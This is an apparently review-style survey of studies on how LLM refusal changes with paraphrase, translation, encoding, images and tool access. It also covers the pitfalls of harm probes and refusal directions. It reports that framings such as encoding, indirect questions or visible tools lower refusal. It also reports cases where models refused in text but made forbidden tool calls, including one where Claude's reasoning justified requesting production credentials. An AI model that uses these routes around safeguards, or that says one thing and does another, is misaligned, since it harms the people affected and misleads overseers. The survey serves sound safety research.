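In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (August 2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms. The forms were the original English, a paraphrase made by machine-translating the request out of English and back, a Chinese translation, English with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. All five models received identical text. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so current models may behave differently. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

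| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 85.7 |

Refusal rates varied by 4 percentage points across forms in GPT-4o and by 13 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plain paraphrase never changed them by more than 2.4 points. Indirect questions lowered refusal in both Gemini models but raised it in DeepSeek-V3.

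Fewer refusals didn't always mean more harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer requests in Chinese than in English, but the share of its answers with usable harmful content was also lower, at 7.8% in Chinese and 14.9% in English. The experimenters cut answers off after 256 tokens, so they may have missed some harmful content.

These averages hide many changes in the answers to individual requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. A model has more chances to fail in five attempts than in one, so Zhou and colleagues also sent two of the models the original wording five times. None of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one, so random variation between runs can't explain the effect in those two models.

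The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests. For 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, they answered the original wording but refused another form. One plausible explanation is that a new form slightly raises or lowers the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, which changes the response only if the request was already near the refusal threshold.

All this assumes that the rewording kept the request's intent. Zhou and colleagues had a Claude model compare each version with the original. It rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. Excluding the versions that failed this check made little difference. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the same Claude model also scored the answers,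 and a human annotator checked its scoring but not its ratings of intent.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, instead checked whether the tested models themselves understood each request. They asked 25 models to describe the request's action, object and goal, and in a separate run to respond to it. They then compared plain and more specific versions of the same request, keeping only pairs in which the model had described both versions adequately. The more specific version lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.8 to 30.8).

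When they required a complete description of both versions, the drop was only 6.4 points. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from imperfect understanding, although the stricter rule also discarded two thirds of the pairs. The specific versions also added context, so they weren't pure rewordings. The study's refusal labels matched human judgement only 77% of the time. Even a perfect description shows only that a model can identify the intent when asked, and the model may not use this when it answers.

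### Paraphrase and a different moral choice

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrase had no detectable effect on another kind of decision. They asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. In one case, where steady rain starts to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, models often chose the dog.

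Li and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having one model paraphrase all 285 questions and two others check the paraphrases, which left 262. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times. The rate at which they chose the person or animal changed by −5.6 to +2.1 points, and every 95% interval included zero. But the interval for Jev 1.13 ran from −22 to +10 points, so a sizeable effect remains possible for that model. Li and colleagues say the result doesn't cover arbitrary rewording.

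This conflicts less with the refusal results than it may seem. Plain paraphrase barely changed average refusal either, and an average over many questions can stay the same while individual choices switch in opposite directions.

Another of their experiments altered the models' written reasoning, which often included a rule such as "living beings come before property". In three Qwen models, replacing that rule with a neutral sentence lowered the rate of choosing the person or animal by 10 to 15 points, but paraphrasing it caused no such drop. The choice evidently depended more on the rule's content than on its wording.

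### What a refusal rate can't show about encoded text

Some safety tests use harmful requests that the model has to decode. If a model refuses 99% of them, it may have recognised the harm, but it may also be refusing everything in an unfamiliar format or failing to read the requests at all. A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish these cases.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, therefore paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes and encoded both sets in the same way. They call the difference between the two refusal rates the *harm gap*:

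$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The table gives refusal rates in percent and the harm gap in percentage points, for one encoding.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
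| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Under the encoding, Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful, while Qwen still distinguished most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. This difference appears only when harmless requests are included. On harmful requests alone, all four models look safe and nearly alike, and Mistral looks far safer than it does in plain text.

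A harm gap of zero doesn't show why a model treats the two sets alike, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also asked the models to decode the text. Llama could decode at least 88% of the harmful requests and did about equally well on the harmless ones, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain its refusals. Mistral had almost identical refusal rates for a different reason. It was given a different encoding, could decode none of it, and refused every request of both kinds.

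Much of Llama's loss came from the sentence that introduced the encoded text, rather than from the encoding. When the researchers put that sentence before ordinary, unencoded requests, Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, up from 10%. The same sentence hardly affected Qwen, whose smaller loss came from the altered text. The introductory sentence and the encoding both change the framing, and a test that always applies them together can't separate their effects.

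The automatic judge also counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the request or missed its point. Two other models checked a sample, and one placed 49% of the counted refusals in that group while the other placed 63%. The rates therefore measure unhelpfulness as much as deliberate refusal. For the encoding in the table, excluding replies that repeated the encoded text barely changed the harm gaps.

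The harmless control can also reveal an improvement that looks like a slight loss of safety when only refusal of harmful requests is measured. Over the published stages of Tülu-3-8B's post-training, refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, while refusal of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points. The plain-text gap grew by about as much, from 55 to 80 points, so the encoded gap stayed about 34 points smaller.

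### A probe that recognised the prompts

A model that refuses harmful and harmless encoded requests equally often may still represent the difference between them. To test this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a harm probe on activations from the plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the harm representation had survived the encoding.

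They withdrew the result because they had tested the probe on encoded versions of the same requests that they had trained it on. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to recognise 200 individual requests without learning anything about harm. Suppose that request $i$ produces a distinctive activation $u_i$ of length 1, that these activations are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that none of them contains any information about harm. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and build the probe

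$$w = \sum_i y_i u_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w^\top u_j \approx y_j$$

The probe sorts its training requests correctly. If the encoded version of request $j$ keeps half of $u_j$, the probe scores it at about $y_j/2$ and still ranks the encoded requests nearly perfectly. On a new request, the score is close to zero whether or not the request is harmful.

When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the probe only on requests it had not seen in training, its scores on encoded text fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its scores on new requests in plain text. Text length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.65, so the weakest of these results may reflect little more than length. The drop suggests that encoding degrades the representation of harm, much as the code disguise in Chua and colleagues' tests nearly erased the harm reading at the prompt. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues say they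 can't tell whether the information is lost or merely unused, because they used only 100 requests of each kind and did not intervene on the activations. Testing any probe on altered copies of its training prompts, including translations, can inflate its scores in the same way.

### Images that give away the answer

Images allow a stricter test because harm can depend on the picture and the request together. Asking how to serve the dish in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh but dangerous if it is spoiled. Asking for a description of the dish is harmless either way. A model with a shared concept of harm should combine the content of the image with the user's intent.

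*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) examined five public benchmarks intended to test such situations. In three of them, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00, without any language model. In a fourth, MSSBench, each photograph appeared with several requests but always had the same label. Probes without access to the request still scored 0.88 to 0.90 on new photographs from MSSBench and the fifth benchmark, VSCBench.

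The probes on the image tokens had no access to information about the request. In the two models studied, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, the image comes before the text, and each token can draw information only from earlier tokens. Changing the request left the activations at the image tokens exactly the same. To look for information about both the image and the request, the researchers used the last token of the prompt.

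Replacing the request with neutral filler or with another prompt's request did flip 10% to 33% of the classifications made by a probe at that token. But any change in the input moves the activations, so these flips don't establish that the probe had been using the request to detect harm. If the activation moves by $\delta$, the probe's score moves by $w^\top\delta$, even when the request doesn't help distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. If all the scores move by a similar amount, many cases can cross the cutoff while their order, and so the AUROC, stays the same, as with the lower harm scores in weaker languages.

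To measure whether the request adds predictive value, one has to train a new probe without it and compare the two:

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \text{AUROC}(\text{image and request}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{image only})$$

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found no gain on new photographs in 12 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and layer, and a gain of at most 0.017 in the other four. The request affected the scores but didn't help to identify harm, because the images alone were enough to predict the labels.

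### Controls for shortcuts in both image and text

One remedy is to pair each photograph with one harmless and one harmful request, so that the image alone doesn't indicate whether the request is harmful. Adding the request raised the AUROC by at least 0.37. But this design introduced a shortcut in the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given a blank grey image scored 0.96, while one given the real photograph scored 0.94.

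Zhang, Qiu and colleagues then built groups of four cases by combining a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A probe that reads only the text gives both requests to act the same score, so it can rank the unsafe case first only half the time. A probe that reads only the image has the same limit. Probes with access to both ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in SmolVLM2.

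This is good evidence that the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but weaker evidence for a single concept of harm that combines them. When the researchers processed the image and the text separately and joined the two sets of activations, probes still succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. A probe can do this by adding one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act. The unsafe case then scores 2 and the others score 1, 1 and 0, so the probe doesn't need a representation of the danger that arises from the combination.

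The image probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. Probes trained on MSSBench and tested on VSCBench, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained and tested on the same benchmark. Moving the cutoff couldn't fix this, because the probes ranked the examples poorly. The probes may have learned visual cues specific to one collection of photographs, so their poor transfer doesn't prove that the models represent harm differently in the two benchmarks.

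A probe can seem better at detecting harm than it is when the same photographs appear in training and testing. A Qwen3-VL-8B probe, with its cutoff chosen to flag about 5% of safe cases, caught 88% of unsafe MSSBench cases when many of the test photographs had also appeared in training, and 30% when all of them were new. As with the encoded requests, the probe had partly learned to recognise individual items.

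### Concept directions from different templates

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction found for a concept depends on the sentences used to find it. They studied models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. For each of many concepts, such as "knife", "gasoline" or "bowl", they generated instructions that mention it and took the direction along which the resulting activations varied most. That direction might reflect how the sentences were built rather than their subject, so they repeated the procedure with different templates, such as "pick up the knife and ..." and "move the knife to ...".

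One study reports that directions for the same concept from different templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts from the same template. The directions also worked about equally well in a defence that weakens dangerous concepts in the model's activations. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time using directions from one family of templates and 8.7% using those from another.

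This makes it unlikely that the directions mainly encode the template. But every template for "knife" contained the word "knife", so a direction that tracked only the word would have passed the same test. In the study's causal check, weakening one dangerous concept reduced unsafe actions involving it by 57 points on average and lowered success on matched harmless tasks by only 1.4 points. But if the instructions name the object, suppressing a representation of its name could produce the same result. A stronger test would describe a knife without naming it, or use the word where no knife is present, as in "knife-edge".

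Stable directions for objects would not amount to a stable direction for harm. In Wen and colleagues' system, a separate language model scores how dangerous each concept is, so the judgement that a knife is dangerous comes from outside the robot's model. The directions also transferred only partly to a different set of tasks. Attacks succeeded 73.4% of the time without a defence, 27.6% with directions learned on another benchmark, and 10.9% with directions learned on the same benchmark.

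If harmful prompts in any two framings share a telltale word, length or set of colours, a direction that tracks only that shortcut can have a high AUROC in both and look like a stable representation of harm. Testing more framings won't expose the mistake if they all preserve the shortcut. Exposing it requires prompts or images that have the shortcut without the harm, or the harm without the shortcut, and that weren't used to find the direction.

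## Does refusal learned in conversation carry over to tool use?

A model given a request in another language or wording still has to write an answer, but giving it tools changes what it can produce. An *agent*, in the simplest sense, is a language model whose prompt lists functions it may call, such as one that sends an email, together with software that runs the calls. Developers train refusal mostly on written answers, so a model could learn to write "I can't help with that" without learning not to call a function that carries out the request.

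### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools in six regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and collected 17,420 usable runs. They counted a run as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final text and revealed no private data there. Even when the system prompt instructed the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, 219 runs were gaps, including some from every model.

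Models sometimes refused a request in writing but still made the forbidden tool call. This happened in 1.0% of Claude's written refusals under a cautious system prompt and in 79.3% of GPT-5.2's (211 of 266) under one that encouraged tool use.

Some of these runs are less contradictory than they sound. The researchers scored the text only after all the calls had finished, so a model could have made a forbidden database query, seen private records and then declined to pass them on. The models are also hard to compare because some avoid tools. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no calls at all in 74%. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models made no forbidden call only 11% to 24% of the time.

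Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that partly separate internal processes produce a model's words and its tool calls, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. They call this the *dual pathway hypothesis* and say that testing it would require looking inside the models. One of their own transcripts fits the hypothesis badly, because Claude's written reasoning led to the tool call. Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt and resolved to respect access controls, but then justified requesting four sets of production credentials on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether they were released.

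### Refusal falls once tools are visible

Before studying the internals of eight open-weight models, Rodríguez and colleagues broke the behavioural change into steps. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B banking requests and a $1,000 limit on transfers. Without tools, the model never advised exceeding the limit, but with a transfer tool it tried to exceed it in up to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. This experiment couldn't separate the steps because it had no condition in which the model could see the tool while the user wanted only a written answer.

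Rodríguez and colleagues added that condition. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies suitable tools for each task, and presented each task in five versions. In plain chat, the user asks for a prose answer and the model has no tools. The agent-role version adds a system prompt that describes the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but supplies none. Two more versions supply the tools while the user still asks for prose, and in one of these the system prompt also tells the model to call tools when it can. In the last version, the user tells the model to carry out the task by calling the tools. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

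| Model | Plain chat | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, system prompt urges calls | User asks for the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
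| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

The refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first column to the last. The agent role alone made little difference. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also urged the model to use them.

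In the three columns with tools, the researchers counted a reply as compliant if it called the target function. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B made a harmful call for about 60% of the requests when tools were visible and a system prompt urged calls, even though the user had asked for prose. This method implies that replies that neither called the function nor declined counted as refusals. If so, the true refusal rate fell by more than the table shows.

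The chat column has a problem with the opposite effect, because AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions that a model without tools can't perform. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to allow for this by not counting replies that cited only a missing ability. But adding up their reply categories in the same way for *harmless* AgentHarm tasks gives refusal rates of 23% to 61% in plain chat. Some of the near-perfect refusal of harmful tasks must therefore come from a general reluctance to take on such requests in chat.

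A separate test that let each task run over several turns makes the overall fall more convincing. Its refusal rates differed from the single-turn rates by 6.3 points on average, in no consistent direction. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 31.6% of tasks over several turns and 7.5% in one, so the 9.6% in the table probably understates how often it would refuse in longer use.

The researchers also built 250 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. They used the same system prompt in chat and tool use, and it forbade disclosing private information to unauthorised people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of improper disclosures in chat, but only 0.4% when the user asked it to send the information with a tool. Refusal also fell clearly in six of the other models. In gpt-oss-20b it fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be chance.

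### The same reading of harm, a higher threshold

Although the models refuse less with tools, they mostly still represent the harm, since a harm direction learned in either setting ranks requests well in the other. The two directions differ, but combining them changed the AUROC on tool prompts by at most 0.02 compared with using the better one alone.

Even when harm scores rank requests well, a drop in refusal could come from a weaker harm signal or a higher threshold for refusing, and refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. In the earlier example about languages, lowering every harm score by 2.5 cut refusal from 98% to 31%. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5.5 without changing the scores would have had the same effect. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing requests that have the same harm score in both settings.

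Rodríguez and colleagues' central result comes from this comparison. In chat, the models refused almost everything, so the chance of refusal hardly depended on how harmful they read a request as being. With tools, refusal was more like a step function, rare below some level of harm as read by the model and common above it. The difference was greatest in the third of requests that the models read as least harmful, where the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools, depending on the model. The difference was smaller for the requests read as most harmful. In all eight models, the refusal threshold was higher with tools.

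It is uncertain how much higher the threshold is with tools than in chat, because in five models the chat threshold lies below the reading of every harmful request tested and had to be extrapolated. If a model refuses a quarter or more of harmless tasks in chat, its threshold there will look very low whether or not it is good at detecting harm. The difference could therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to do these tasks in chat. Measuring how often models refuse harmless tasks with tools would help separate this reluctance from their response to harm, as it did for encoded text.

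The readings themselves also fell. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, 81% to 100% of requests had a lower harm reading with tools, by an average of 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the same shift along 400 random directions, and the shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles. Adding tools moves the activations a long way in general, and some of that movement lies along the harm direction, so the lower readings are not good evidence of a weaker harm signal. If this movement has nothing to do with harm, correcting for it would raise the readings with tools and make the difference in thresholds larger.

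For requests that a model refused in both settings, refusal was also generally easier to disrupt with tools than in chat.

### Which neurons support the reading

A low cosine between two directions doesn't show whether the model computes them with different parts. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measured how much individual neurons in four late layers contribute to a harm direction estimated from both settings together. A neuron with activation $a_j$ adds the vector $a_j o_j$ to the residual stream, where $o_j$ is its fixed list of output weights. Its contribution along the shared direction $\hat{r}$, and the change in that contribution between harmless and harmful requests, are

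$$s_j = a_j\,(o_j^\top \hat{r}), \qquad \Delta s_j = \bar{s}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

The weights are the same in chat and tool use, so any difference in $\Delta s_j$ between the two settings comes from how active the neuron is. Within each setting, the neuron rankings from two halves of the data were almost identical, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 except in gpt-oss-20b. Between chat and tool use, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45.

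To test whether these differences matter, the researchers selected the neurons that contributed more in one setting than in the other and disabled them by holding them at their average activation for harmless requests. In all seven dense models (those without separate expert networks), disabling a setting's own neurons lowered its harm reading more than disabling the other setting's neurons did, whenever the researchers selected at least 800 neurons. It also lowered the reading more than disabling random neurons matched by layer and size of contribution.

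So partly different neurons support the harm reading in the two settings. But the experiment measured that reading, not refusals, so it doesn't show that different neurons produce the refusals. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent separation. In gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, the test failed even for neurons.

### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the same requests in conversation and in tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat prompt, a prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and added pressure to comply. In one example, a user wants a patient's full record without filing an access request. They used twenty fixed rules, such as one against retrieving protected health data, to determine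 whether a tool call was unsafe.

Their main measure, *conditioned divergence*, ignores every request that the model didn't refuse in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 51.9%. Command-R-7B had the lowest divergence of the five models, 9.8%, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

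The measure is easier to interpret alongside the rate of unsafe calls over all harmful requests, which was 54.4% for Qwen. Together, the figures imply that Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it refused in chat and about 62% of those it accepted. A refusal in chat is therefore a poor predictor of whether Qwen will carry out the same request with a tool. The added pressure raised Qwen's divergence to 65.7% and Mistral's from 28.7% to 34.7%, but left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other three models. Explicit safety instructions reduced divergence in all five models, to 3% in Gemma but only to 39% in Qwen.

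### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues then measured what they call a refusal direction, computed at the last token before the answer. It is actually a harm direction, because they built it from harmful and harmless chat prompts. Its cosine similarities with a direction based on whether the model refused were 0.69 to 0.86.

The projection on this direction fell in four of the five models when the same request came with tools. With tools, a low projection predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Between 73% and 100% of the calls models made on harmful requests were unsafe, so the projection probably predicts mostly whether the model calls a tool at all.

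For a causal test, the researchers used activation patching. They took a request's activation with tools and gave it the projection it had had in chat, leaving everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged:

$$x' = x_{\text{tool}} + \left(\hat{r}^\top x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{r}^\top x_{\text{tool}}\right)\hat{r}$$

If the weaker signal were the whole explanation, this should bring most of the refusals back.

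| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Conditioned divergence (%) | Cosine, chat and tool directions | AUROC for unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed (%) | Reversed by a safe call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 24 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 90 | 3 |
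| Command-R-7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 34 | 6 |

Patching reversed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, though the 90%, for Gemma, is based on only about 39 calls. Most of these reversals happened because the model stopped calling tools, and 80% to 96% of the calls that patched models still made were unsafe. Adding more of the direction had a similar effect. In Mistral, Gemma and Llama, the largest addition that left the text coherent also removed 82% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests. The direction seems to affect whether these models call tools much more than which calls they make.

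A model can also cause harm without calling a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied requests that asked a model to fetch a web page and use it for something harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of these requests, but 64.5% of its replies without a call were harmful because it answered from what it had learned in training. A test that counts every missing call as safe would have marked the model safe on the other 92.2% of requests.

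### When removing the direction increased refusal

Ablating a direction that drives refusal should reduce refusals. In Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts, ablation reduced refusals in Command-R (68% to 33%), Mistral (49% to 33%) and, slightly, Llama (71% to 59%), but increased them in Qwen (78% to 94%) and Gemma (66% to 100%). Ablating random directions changed the rate by no more than two points in any model, so the increases aren't a general effect of ablation.

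The most likely explanation is the method for choosing the direction. Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for its effect on refusal and its lack of side effects, whereas Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the harmful and harmless averages were farthest apart. That rule tends to favour late layers, where activations are larger, and it selected layers 81% to 84% of the way through every model. When Gupta and colleagues later applied the older check for side effects, only Command-R's direction passed. Ablating Gemma's direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a hundred times the permitted amount.

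Refusals may also have risen because ablation sets a projection to zero, which isn't a neutral value if harmful and harmless prompts both lie well to one side of it. Removing the direction could then push a prompt further towards the harmful side. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of the direction with the average activation removed, which should reduce this problem, but refusals still rose in both models.

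A direction can thus separate harmful from harmless prompts, and even predict unsafe calls, without being what the model uses to refuse. The projection does fall in Qwen and Gemma, but it's hard to say that this causes the loss of refusal. The low success of patching in Qwen is also ambiguous, because patching a poorly chosen direction might fail even if a weaker refusal signal were the true cause.

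### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a weakened signal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues attribute it to a higher threshold. They disagree less than it seems, because both read a harmful-minus-harmless direction just before the answer and find that the reading usually falls with tools. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare refusal at equal readings, so their results don't rule out a higher threshold. They also didn't compare the fall with shifts along random directions, and Rodríguez and colleagues found similar shifts in all directions.

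Patching reversed a quarter or less of the unsafe calls in three of the five models, as would be expected if the threshold for refusal were higher with tools. Suppose again that the threshold is 3 in chat and 5.5 with tools. If a request scores 5 in chat and 4 with tools, patching raises its score with tools back to 5, but the model still complies because 5 is below 5.5.

Llama-3.1-70B, the only model in both studies, fits this account best. Its chat and tool directions are far apart in both, with a cosine of 0.26 in Rodríguez and colleagues' data and 0.21 in Gupta and colleagues'. Gupta and colleagues detected no drop in its signal with tools, yet it made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, which a weaker signal can't explain. The details are less certain, because its rate of unsafe calls in that study varies from 29% to 61% between experiments for unexplained reasons,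 and Rodríguez and colleagues did find lower harm readings in this model with tools.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that the signal really weakens, from an experiment that kept the user's request fixed. The researchers added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and used a direction learned in chat to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests were minimal rewrites of the harmful ones. Unless stated otherwise, the tool descriptions in the table are in JSON, the structured format that software normally uses for them.

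| Prompt | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat with harmless text of similar length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool descriptions added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same descriptions as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
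| Descriptions with words replaced by nonsense | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions' format did more than their content to make harm harder to read. Harm was still fairly readable with plain-text descriptions, but not with meaningless descriptions in JSON. Shifting every request's score by the same amount can't lower the AUROC, so harmful and harmless requests must have become harder to separate along this direction.

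Pan, Yang and colleagues averaged the change in activations that the JSON format caused on harmful requests, then subtracted it from Llama-3.1-8B's activations as the model processed agent prompts. At moderate strength, this raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, but doubling the strength made most of the output unusable. They don't report subtracting a random direction for comparison in this test, so some of the increase could come from general disruption, though disruption alone would be unlikely to produce coherent refusals.

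Both accounts are probably right for Llama-3.1-8B. Tool descriptions make harm harder to detect along the chat direction, and the model is less likely to refuse even when the reading along that direction is the same. Evidence for the second account, a higher refusal threshold, comes from more models. "Threshold" here describes how refusal varies with that reading, and nobody has found the component that sets it.

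### Wording, reasoning and closed models

In both main studies, the prompt wording changes along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts never mention tools, while their tool prompts often name one. They say they therefore can't attribute the remaining failures to the tools. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the AgentHarm request unchanged and used three phrasings of each instruction, but "answer in prose" and "use the tools" are still different tasks. Pan, Yang and colleagues' experiment is cleaner on this point. Given the same user requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful ones in chat and 3% as an agent.

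The internal measurements mostly come from models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning before acting could give a model more chance to use its internal representation of harm. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent unsafe tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira let their models reason, and Claude's reasoning sometimes ended in a justification for the forbidden call.

This kind of measurement requires open weights, so closed models can only be studied through their behaviour. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 image-reading models tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Failures to refuse rose in every model, but only by 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points in the five closed ones, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A smaller effect is unsurprising because these tools only help a model inspect a picture and can't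 carry out the harmful act. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture left the failure rate almost the same (34.2% against 34.0%), so the new visual detail wasn't the main cause.

JSON tool descriptions may not reduce refusal in all closed models either. Pan, Yang and colleagues had models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it, with the tool descriptions in either JSON or plain text. Plain text raised refusal of harmful requests from 6% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 80% in Gemini 3.1 Flash. In GPT-5.4-mini it lowered refusal from 66% to 57%, although the model's overall accuracy across harmful and harmless requests improved.

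Refusal training on text can still be useful for agents. The models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests and for 8% to 90% of harmful ones, so harm influenced the decision to call. When the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training, unsafe calls fell in all three cases where the model remained willing to use tools for harmless requests. Some unsafe calls remained, and each result comes from a single training run. Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't determine which stage of training creates the difference between chat and tools.

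## Does the assistant character have one representation across contexts and languages?

By default, chat models answer as a helpful character that researchers call the Assistant. Refusing harmful requests is one of its habits. A *base model*, trained only to continue text, can write in almost anyone's voice, and post-training teaches it to answer as the Assistant. If a model represents the Assistant the same way everywhere, a developer could measure how far any answer departs from it. But a measure calibrated on English chats could be inaccurate in other languages or settings if the representation changes there.

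### Persona vectors

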